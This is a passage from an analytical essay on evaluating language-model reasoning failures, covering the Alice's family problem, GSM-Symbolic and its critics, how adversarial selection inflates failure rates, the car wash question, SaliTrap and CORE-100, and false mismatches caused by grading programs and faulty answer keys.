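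The new wording fits the evidence better. Even a revision of the preprint that kept the old title contains the sentence "We do not conclude entire absence of reasoning from the observations." When the better models answered correctly, their reasoning was usually correct too. One of them, o1-preview, solved the original problem, the version with Bob, and the cousins problem almost every time.

After o1-preview succeeded on the problem about cousins, the researchers wrote the one about colleagues to see whether they could make that model fail too. Its success rate was below 60% on one variation and above 80% on another. Citing Karl Popper's principle of falsifiability, they say that benchmark designers should try everything to break a model. That is a sensible way to look for a counterexample, but results on a problem selected adversarially can't show how often o1-preview fails on simple problems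 in general.

Publishing the problem may have made it a less reliable test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released soon after the first version of the preprint, was the first model to do very well on the original problem, but it did much worse on the unpublished version with Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included problems like Alice's. To check whether such training could cause this gap, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples from the original template. Its score on most of the original variations rose from around 0 to around 100%, but it still did badly on the version with Bob. A model can therefore learn to pass the test without learning to solve closely related problems, though the experiment doesn't prove that this happened with Claude.

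The newest models in the revised preprint, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, date from early 2025, so their results are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The templates are public and cheap to run, but Llama's training shows why anyone repeating the study would need new templates as well.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In a larger study from the same year, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) also changed the numbers in existing problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, into templates. They then generated 50 versions of each question with new names and numbers, giving 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra conditions. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added a clause to each question that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, a boy picks kiwis on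 three days and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
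| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

These drops, and the variation in scores between versions, led Mirzadeh and colleagues to hypothesize that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

The drops in the second column of scores are much less impressive than they look. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, compares each model's score on the original questions with its score on the new ones. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Across all the models, the post reports weak evidence of a decline. The variation between versions is also unsurprising. If a model has an independent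 79.1% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, chance alone will give its score a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation for Gemma2-9b-it was 3.0 points.

Two of the four significant results, the fall for Gemma-7b and the rise for Llama3-8b, may come from copying errors. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7b has exactly the same mean and standard deviation on the new questions as Gemma-7b-it, a separately tuned version, although Gemma-7b scored 50% on the original questions and Gemma-7b-it scored 33%. The two Llama3-8b models also share a mean and standard deviation. Different models are unlikely to match so closely.

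The new questions were also harder. Ivanova and colleagues found that a template based on a problem with 62 toys generated totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that these larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly by 4.5 points. The model's score on the whole benchmark fell by 5.9 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and confirmed that the numbers in the new questions tended to be larger. Using a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others, they found a significant change in eight of the 20 language models, before correcting for the 20 comparisons. Gemma-7b was not among the eight. Accounting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of them.

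The strongest evidence against a general weakness is that the eight models seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's decline disappeared when the researchers asked it to write a program and had a computer do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. Only two models seemed to be simply repeating patterns from training. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from the models' behaviour, but no single explanation fits all eight.

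A non-significant result doesn't mean there was no decline. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the study could easily miss a real fall of five points. Długosz and colleagues also tested only small models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results may not hold for larger ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a question will still get it right every time if only the names change. A model that answers the original correctly should therefore have a 100% chance of answering the renamed version correctly, and Gemma2-9b falls short of this. This is the counterexample argument again, and it works even if the average score doesn't fall.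 But it refutes only the claim that the model is an ideal reasoner. The researchers admit that people don't quite meet this standard either, although they think people very rarely make errors on such simple questions.

Nezhurina and colleagues, who broadly share this view, also think GSM-Symbolic is weak evidence against strong models. They point out that GPT-4o's scores varied by about 7 points across versions of that benchmark, compared with 67 points on the problem about Alice's family.

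### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The results with irrelevant clauses are much harder to dismiss. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on those questions than on the originals. In one later test, though, the main problem was the clauses themselves. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, hadn't released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the rerun used 945 new ones with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. The models' scores fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, scores fell by between zero and two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

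The rerun used the same version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so its recovery can't be due to progress in AI. According to the post, the models reasonably guessed that a questioner who mentions something wants them to use it. For example, in one rejected clause, some of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the total.

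Using a language model to check the clauses may be circular. If language models share a tendency to treat irrelevant details as relevant, the checker might reject the clauses that would expose it. Claude Opus also checked the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The fall was close to zero with either model's selection, but a check by people would be more convincing.

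Ambiguity also can't easily explain another of the 2024 results. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two small models eight solved examples in which the correct solution ignored the extra clause. This should have made the convention clear, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Some individual errors are also informative, whatever the average score. One question asks how much a customer should pay now for school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This error is a counterexample to the claim that o1-preview always handled such problems correctly.

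### From "not always" to "cannot"

A counterexample of this kind refutes the claim that a model always solves such problems. The claim that a model cannot solve them means that it fails on every such problem, however anyone asks, so a counterexample can refute that claim too. GPT-4's near-perfect record on versions with one sister is a counterexample to the claim that it couldn't solve problems like Alice's.

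The claim of a general weakness is that failures are common across many kinds of simple problem. Repeating a few prompts provides little evidence for this. Suppose a model is given four variations of a problem, 60 times each, and always succeeds on two and always fails on the other two. Its average is 50%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if we treat the 240 responses as independent. But if we want to know how it would do on new variations, we have a sample of four, and the standard error is about 29 points. Running each variation 600 times would reduce only the first standard error.

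Nezhurina and colleagues name the small number and limited diversity of their variations as a key limitation, and recommend generating problems by a systematic procedure. Malek, Ge and colleagues took this approach in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), using easy problems that included counting and logic, and found that leading models of the time still failed frequently. Such evidence can support a general claim, at least about the kinds of problem the procedure generates.

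Ullman objected to building such generators because developers could train a model on their output until it passed, without anyone learning what it had understood. Llama's results on the questions about Alice's family show that this is a real risk. But Ullman also holds that even a model that passed every variation might not have theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the processes behind the answers. If so, passing would barely count as evidence of theory of mind, though failing would still count against it. That may be a reasonable starting point for a sceptic, but no set of questions could then settle whether a model has theory of mind.

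In their study of the Alice's family problem, Nezhurina and colleagues added the sentence "Alice is female", which the word "she" had already made clear. Average accuracy rose, with especially large gains for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. The researchers see this as more evidence of fragility, since a redundant sentence shouldn't matter. The result is also open to a more favourable reading. The added sentence didn't supply a method for solving the problem, so the models that improved must already have had much of what they needed.

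## The view that lists of failures understate what models can do

The original wording of the problem about Alice's family made some models look less able than they were. Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often give this impression of language models. Bowman uses "underclaiming" for claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

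Bowman agrees that hype is a problem, but thinks researchers overcorrect for it. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe an expert who says the system doesn't understand language. It may then ignore the same expert's warning that the system is biased, even if the warning is right. Bowman also expects people to prepare badly for more powerful systems if they misjudge the ones they already have.

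### Old failures cited against new models

In 2017, Jia and Liang wrote a program that altered examples from SQuAD, a popular reading-comprehension test, in ways that misled many of the best systems but not people. Other researchers kept citing this result as if it described neural networks in general. Bowman's examples include an award-winning 2020 paper that cites it for a claim about "current deep learning systems". By then, newer systems had cut the error rates on the altered examples roughly in half. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely answers overlap with the correct ones.

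| System | Year | Original test | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a major 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Anyone who read the literature then would have compared the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. On one set of commonsense puzzles, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a very similar design, got 96%.

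Reports of failures also go out of date faster than reports of successes, because developers try to preserve what a model does well and fix what it does badly. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available models, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

### How selection inflates a failure rate

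A model will score zero on a test made only of its own errors, however rare those errors are. In Nie and colleagues' study, confirmed errors made up only 9.52% of the examples, but the model would get every question wrong on a test built from just those.

Bowman adds that a careful person could also score zero on a test of this kind. Many questions about language are matters of judgement, so even a well-qualified reader will sometimes disagree with the majority answer. A test made up only of those questions would make that reader look completely incompetent.

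Selection is usually less extreme than this, but it can still change a score enormously. Suppose a model errs on a share *e* of a large pool of questions. The author of a probe bank keeps each question the model got right with probability *q*, and each question it got wrong with probability *kq*, so errors are *k* times as likely to be kept. The kept errors make up *ekq* of the original pool and the kept successes make up (1 − *e*)*q*. The *q* cancels, which leaves

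failure rate in the bank = *ek* / (*ek* + 1 − *e*)

If the model errs on 1% of the pool and errors are 50 times as likely to be kept, the bank's failure rate is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. Here are some other combinations:

| Errors in the pool | No selection | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 34% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 72% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 93% | over 99% |

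A reader who sees only the bank can't tell how often the model errs on the pool the questions came from. A failure rate of 34% on the bank could mean an error rate of 1%, 5% or 34% on the pool, depending on how the author chose the questions. A model that fails 5 of 12 probes might err on about 1.4% of the pool if *k* was 50. Authors rarely know *k* exactly, but they can report how many questions they tried and how many they threw away.

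Adversarial selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 1% of the questions in the pool wrong and share half of their errors. If someone builds a bank from the first model's errors, the first model will score 0% and the second will score 50%, although they are equally reliable on the pool.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, someone posted on Mastodon that they had asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

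The question spread widely, and Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* soon reported a larger test. Wunderlich was writing for Opper, a company that sells access to language models and tools for giving them more context. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single call, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. The published scores add up to 106 correct answers in 530 calls, or 20%.

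A single call could be very misleading. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly chose "drive" at first, but argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made much the same argument and chose "walk" every time.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question in the same format, and 71.5% chose "drive", a higher score than 46 of the 53 models got over ten runs. The post gives the number as 48, which overlooks two models that scored eight out of ten. The other 28.5% of people chose "walk", though presumably almost all of them know that you can't wash a car that isn't there. They were answering quickly and may not have thought about it. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks the relevant knowledge, although ten wrong answers in a row would be stronger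 evidence.

Wunderlich's explanation of the models' errors is inconsistent. Wunderlich writes in the post about the 33 models that never succeeded, "The correct answer isn't accessible to them." A few paragraphs later, Wunderlich writes that lack of capability is not why models fail, and recommends giving them better context. Opper has a commercial interest in this advice. Readers can download the full data and check the counts, but the explanation calls for more caution.

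### Changing the instructions

One of the 33 models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a separate experiment shows that it could reach the correct answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) changed the distance in the question to 100 metres and gave it to the model with six different sets of instructions, 20 times each. Some of the instructions came from the design of an interview-coaching program that Jo, an independent researcher, works on. One set, called STAR, told the model to write down the situation, task, action and result. Another gave it a profile of a user whose car was parked in the driveway.

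| Instructions | Answers recommending "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser and user profile | 30% |
| Adviser and STAR | 85% |
| Adviser, STAR and user profile | 95% |
| All of these, with further background | 100% |

The STAR instructions contain no facts about cars. Jo thinks they work because the model has to write down the task before it answers. In all 17 correct responses under STAR, the task line was mainly about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash." In the three wrong ones, it was about getting the person there.

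Even without instructions, the model could correct itself. When it recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model changed its answer in 95% of cases. Jo acknowledges that this is a leading question. It reveals the difficulty, but the model still had to work out how to resolve it.

The experiment also nearly led to a serious underestimate of model ability. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", couldn't classify responses that mentioned both, and gave every set of instructions a score of 0%.

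Two weeks later, Jo found that the improvement could disappear in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 20 runs with the short STAR prompt, and then in all of 100 further runs. Jo then put the same STAR steps inside the coaching program's real system prompt, which had more than 60 lines. (A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question.) With one user profile the model never recommended driving, and with another it did in 6 of 20 runs.

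Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. This doesn't seem to be typical. Jo also used a program to search each response for any mention that the car had to be at the car wash, and the published counts imply that 29 of the 34 failures with the long prompt had none. Most of the failures therefore show no sign that the model worked out the problem after committing to an answer.

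The long prompt also differed from the short one in many other ways, including telling the model to act as a job candidate. And because Jo didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without instructions, we can't tell how much the STAR steps helped it.

### SaliTrap

The car wash question is a single example, but Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a set of 1,145 questions, called SaliTrap, around the same kind of mistake. Each question describes a plan that can't work and surrounds it with details that invite a calculation. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. Another asks how much change a supermarket will give a customer who pays with amusement park tokens.

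Wu and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models failed when they built SaliTrap. They gave each candidate question to one of four models and kept it only if the model failed and the question sounded natural enough. If the model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide the problem better. The researchers then repeated the test five times to check that the failure wasn't a fluke. They state that SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses "rather than estimate how often these failures occur in everyday use".

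The researchers tested 12 models, including the four they had used to select questions. Claude Opus 4.7, one of those four, did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, while eight models avoided fewer than 30%. The paper doesn't say how many questions were included because Opus 4.7 had failed them. If a quarter were, and it failed all of those again, it must have avoided about 73% of the traps in the rest. Opus 4.7 also rewrote questions and judged responses while the researchers were building the set, which is another reason not to give much weight to its first place.

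To avoid a trap, the model has to point out the problem early and decline to do the calculation. It fails if its response mentions that the supermarket won't accept the tokens but works out the change anyway. The right-hand column below shows how often each model raised the problem anywhere in its response, as estimated from the published rates.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Raised the problem at some point |
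|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | about 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | about 77% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | about 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | about 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | about 45% |

GLM-5.1 looks far worse than Opus 4.7 in the first column but almost the same in the second. (These estimates conflict with the paper's figures for responses that never raise the problem, which are 31.1% for Opus 4.7. But with that figure, the categories for Opus 4.7 add up to about 111%. They fit if the 31.1% also includes responses that raised the problem late.)

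To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to responses that had noticed the problem early but complied anyway. They tried three new prompts on four models. The first warned that the task might be impossible and told the model to check. The second told the model outright that the question was a trap and asked it to explain why. The third removed the story and asked whether the central claim was realistic. These are the percentages of failures that became full passes:

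| New prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to check | 60.1 | 89.6 | 98.8 | 92.9 |
| Told it is a trap | 95.5 | 90.4 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
| Story removed | 94.1 | 91.3 | 96.5 | 90.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the fault is one of "elicitation, not competence". But they ran this experiment only on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so we would expect the model to know about it. For Claude Opus 4.6, those cases made up just 13.2% of the questions. The experiment left out the responses that never mentioned the problem, where the model is most likely to lack the knowledge. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues more cautiously note that these comparisons don't by themselves establish what a model knows internally.

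A test on all 1,145 questions gives better evidence. When the prompt told the models to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible, GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. Many of the original failures were therefore elicitation failures. But GLM-5.1 still failed 43% of the questions and V4 Pro failed 57%, even with this prompt, the most effective of the three the researchers tried.

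### Whether the fixes improve reasoning

Every question in SaliTrap describes an impossible task, so a model that called everything impossible would get a perfect score. Jo's experiment has the same weakness, because "drive" was always the right answer. A prompt that only made the model more cautious, or more inclined to recommend driving, would appear to improve its reasoning.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with pairs of questions. (This Li is not the author of the probe banks described earlier.) In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry and reverses the answer people prefer. A model that understands the hidden requirement should change its answer too. The researchers used people's ratings to select a set of 100 pairs, called CORE-100, before any model had seen them.

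Four models took both CORE-100 and SaliTrap. The car wash column covers the 16 CORE-100 questions in which some object has to be at the destination. The last column shows how often a model still acted as if a hidden requirement existed after the researchers had removed it.

| Model | SaliTrap, traps avoided | CORE-100, requirement present | Car wash type only | CORE-100, needless caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
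| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 92% | 47% | 31% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 96% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 99% | 96% | 12% |

The gap between the first two columns of scores is what we would expect if SaliTrap's selection had greatly inflated the failure rate. But selection can't be the only reason, because CORE-100 has different questions and asks for a choice between two options, which is easier than objecting to a user's plan unprompted. Some models may also have done better because the car wash question is famous.

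CORE-100 also supports the critics of these models. GPT-5.4 failed more than half of the car wash questions, even though nobody had selected them because models failed them. The scores in the second column are too high, because needless caution earns full marks there. The human raters chose the cautious option in about 10% of the cases where it wasn't needed, and GPT-5.4 did so in 31%.

Li and colleagues then tested whether four models did better when told to think step by step, list the conditions for achieving the goal, or break the goal into steps. They measured the change in selectivity, which is the rate of cautious answers when the requirement is present minus the rate when it is absent. Only one of the 12 results was a statistically reliable improvement, a small gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly less selective,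 because it became more cautious where caution wasn't needed.

These results weaken the claim that a better prompt would fix such errors. GPT-5.4 could have gained about eight percentage points on questions where the requirement was present, but each instruction recovered only 0.4 of a point, while stating the requirement in the question recovered 5.4 points. The answer format may partly explain the instructions' small effect. The models had to give their choice on the first line, which could have stopped them from using any reasoning they wrote afterwards, whereas Jo's STAR prompt let the model reason first.

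A separate experiment suggests that some models take account of the need to bring the car but don't give it enough weight. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" for trips to a car wash and, for comparison, a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Qwen3-32B switched from walking to driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. So the model favoured driving at shorter distances when the car needed washing, but it would still have favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. It would be misleading to say either that this model lacks the relevant knowledge or that it has the knowledge and only needs a reminder.

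### Failures that users meet

Even if a better prompt produces the right answer, critics can reply that most people won't use it. Anyone who thinks of telling a model to check whether the car needs to be at the car wash has already solved the problem. Everyone else gets the model's default answer, so an elicitation failure affects them in the same way as any other wrong answer.

The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tested this in ordinary chat apps in May 2026, asking the question once in each setting. Of 51 new runs, 21 failed. All the GPT models failed with extended reasoning switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode, where the software decides how long to reason, but passed in both modes that a user could select. Several of these models were therefore able to answer the question, but people who left the settings alone still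 got the wrong advice.

The same tests show how quickly a list of failures can go out of date. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. Mistral's app went the other way, answering correctly in two of three modes in March but in none after the company introduced a newer model. Each setting was run only once, so some of these changes could be chance. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose "drive" while GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 chose "walk", again on one call each. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, so these results are weak evidence about them.

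Much of the disagreement comes from treating two different quantities as one. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that a model answers question *x* correctly under instructions *c*. A claim about what the model can do concerns the highest value of *p*(*x*, *c*) under any fair instructions. A claim about what users experience concerns the average

Σ *u*(*c*) *p*(*x*, *c*)

where *u*(*c*) is the share of users who ask under instructions *c*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the car wash question, Jo's best instructions gave 100% and the bare question gave 0%. If one user in a hundred wrote the STAR instructions and everyone else asked the bare question, fewer than 1% of users would get the right answer.

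Someone who thinks failure lists understate models can use Jo's result to reject the claim that Sonnet 4.5 couldn't answer the question. To argue that the instructions improved its reasoning, they would also need to show that it recommends walking when the car can stay at home, for instance when the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. They can't conclude that the model is reliable in ordinary use. A critic can say that the model gave bad advice under the conditions tested and that developers should fix it, but can't infer from a selected list how often users get bad advice. Measuring that would require a sample of the questions people really ask, with the settings they really use, and none of these studies has one.

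## How often a mismatch is not the model's error

Li's reviewers confirmed 61 of 65 mismatches as model errors. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, physicists checked 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed, and attributed 12 of the failures to the model, 95 to the grading program, and 143 to the question or its answer key. The earlier figure of 19 model errors in 308 cases also includes two benchmarks that the researchers audited differently. A list of mismatches can therefore consist almost entirely of model errors or contain very few, and nobody can tell which without reading the responses.

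### Where false mismatches come from

A false mismatch can start anywhere between the writing of the question and the final comparison. These are the main causes, with an example of each:

| Cause | Response | Answer key | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Lena needs 4 packs, which gives her 24 pens." | 4 | The extractor takes the last number, 24 |
| Format | "Fifty years" | 50 years | The program compares words and gives half marks |
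| Missed equivalence | P/(3√6) | (√6/18)P | The expressions are equal but look different |
| Wrong key | 14 bags | 2 bags | The question says there are 14 bags |
| Faulty question | Any number | One particular number | The question mentions ten stalls, then "the twenty stalls" |
| Cut-off output | Correct working with no final answer | 4 | The response reached its length limit |

The examples about packs of pens are invented. "Fifty years" comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), and the formula for the tension in a rope comes from the physics audit. The bags and stalls come from two sets of school maths problems that Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked by hand in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* The bags question describes 28 cookies in 14 bags and asks how many bags there are. Its author probably meant to ask how many cookies were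 in each bag.

Cut-off output is a borderline case. If the tester set the limit too low, the mismatch is the tester's fault. If the limit is a real part of the task, the model has failed to finish within it, but that isn't evidence that its answer would have been wrong.

Extraction failures are often rare but can greatly affect scores. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a program found no answer in 5,237 of 345,600 multiple-choice responses (1.5%), and the researchers scored them all as wrong. The effect can be much larger on harder formats. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the choice of extraction method alone can move scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

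Trivial differences in format can make a checker reject a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers. Counting only the kinds of answer each checker is meant to handle, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, or between 57.5% and 88.3% without the answers Xin made up for the test. For one checker, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. It would accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Xin added stray full stops more often than real models do, so testers shouldn't expect these rates in practice. But two configurations of the same software gave different verdicts on about half of the answers, so anyone who reports a score should also report which checker they used and how they set it up.

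### Why the problem grows as models improve

Let *e* be the share of answers that are really wrong. Let *s* be the share of those errors that the program marks as mismatches, and *f* the share of right answers that it wrongly marks as mismatches. The mismatch rate is then

*m* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the real errors and the second covers the false mismatches. Solving for the true error rate gives

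*e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

as long as *s* is larger than *f*. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for graders, in terms of right answers instead of wrong ones.

Suppose the program catches every error (*s* = 1) and wrongly rejects 5% of right answers (*f* = 0.05). For every 1,000 answers, we would expect:

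| True error rate | Real errors | False mismatches | Share of mismatches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 35 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 5% | 50 | about 48 | 51% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

The program is equally accurate in every row. A tester who skipped the review and counted every mismatch as a model error would be right about nine mismatches in ten with a weak model, but wrong about seven in ten with a model that errs 2% of the time. Skipping the review would also understate the improvement from one model to the other. Their true error rates differ by a factor of 15, but their mismatch rates, 33.5% and 6.9%, would differ by a factor of about five.

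In practice *f* tends to rise as *e* falls, which makes the lower rows of this table too optimistic. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a strong open model's answers to maths problems. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder sets. They also did worse with strong models than with weak ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because only the strong models solve the hardest problems, whose answers are difficult to compare.

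The difference in answer length probably explains part of the gap between Li's audit and the physicists', but GPT-5.6-Sol is also far more capable than the small models Li tested, so there were fewer real errors to find. On the PRISM-Physics benchmark, the physicists found that the grader was wrong in 48 of 74 cases and the question or answer key was at fault in the other 26, so none of the 74 was the model's error.

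The figure of 12 model errors in 250 is probably too low, though. On two of the four benchmarks, the model had up to five attempts, and the physicists saw a question only if the grader had rejected every attempt, so they never saw one that the model got wrong four times and right once. On one of those benchmarks, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed about 21% of its attempts after the researchers had removed the faulty questions. The reviewers also counted every faulty question as a benchmark error, even if the model had also made a mistake.

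Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and gave different verdicts on 56. Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the grader or the benchmark, so they don't affect the model's error count. But in 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't, which is nearly twice the final number of model errors. Even if a third reviewer had decided all 22 against it, the model would have been at fault on at most 34 of the 250 questions. The main conclusion still holds, but the exact count depends on some difficult judgements.

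### Inconsistent models or inconsistent grading

False mismatches can also make a model look more erratic than it is. Suppose a model picks the right option every time, but writes "Option B" after one version of the prompt and "(2)" after another. A scoring program that recognises only the first style will make accuracy appear to depend on the prompt's wording.

Hua and colleagues tried to measure how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is of this kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates per benchmark. They graded the answers by traditional methods where these existed, and also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the key. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and doesn't use a written answer.

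The researchers ranked the models under each template, then measured how closely the rankings agreed across templates. On their scale, 1 means the order never changes and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The MATH row covers all seven models, while the other rows cover the same four open models under both kinds of grading.

| Benchmark | Traditional grading | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
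| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Changing the grading removed most of the instability on ARC-Challenge. MATH had little instability to remove, because the traditional grading program already simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. Good grading rules can therefore be as stable as a model judge, at least where the rules for equivalence are clear.

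The result for GPQA Diamond is less reassuring, because the four models' rankings agreed only moderately even with the model judge. Hua and colleagues also report a figure of 0.90 for this benchmark, but that includes three commercial models, and adding models that are clearly better than the rest makes any ranking look more stable.

Some of the sensitivity to templates comes from the models themselves. Three students graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The other 27% had answers graded right under some templates and wrong under others. That is a substantial share, although Hua and colleagues see these results as evidence that templates have very little effect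 on correctness. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes, but inconsistent grading may explain a few.

Both findings can be true because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. A model could get 80% of the questions right under every template while getting a different 80% right each time. Someone who only wants the average can ignore this, but it matters for a probe bank because a claim that a model fails a particular task depends on how the model does on that task when the wording changes.

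### Incomplete and wrong answer keys

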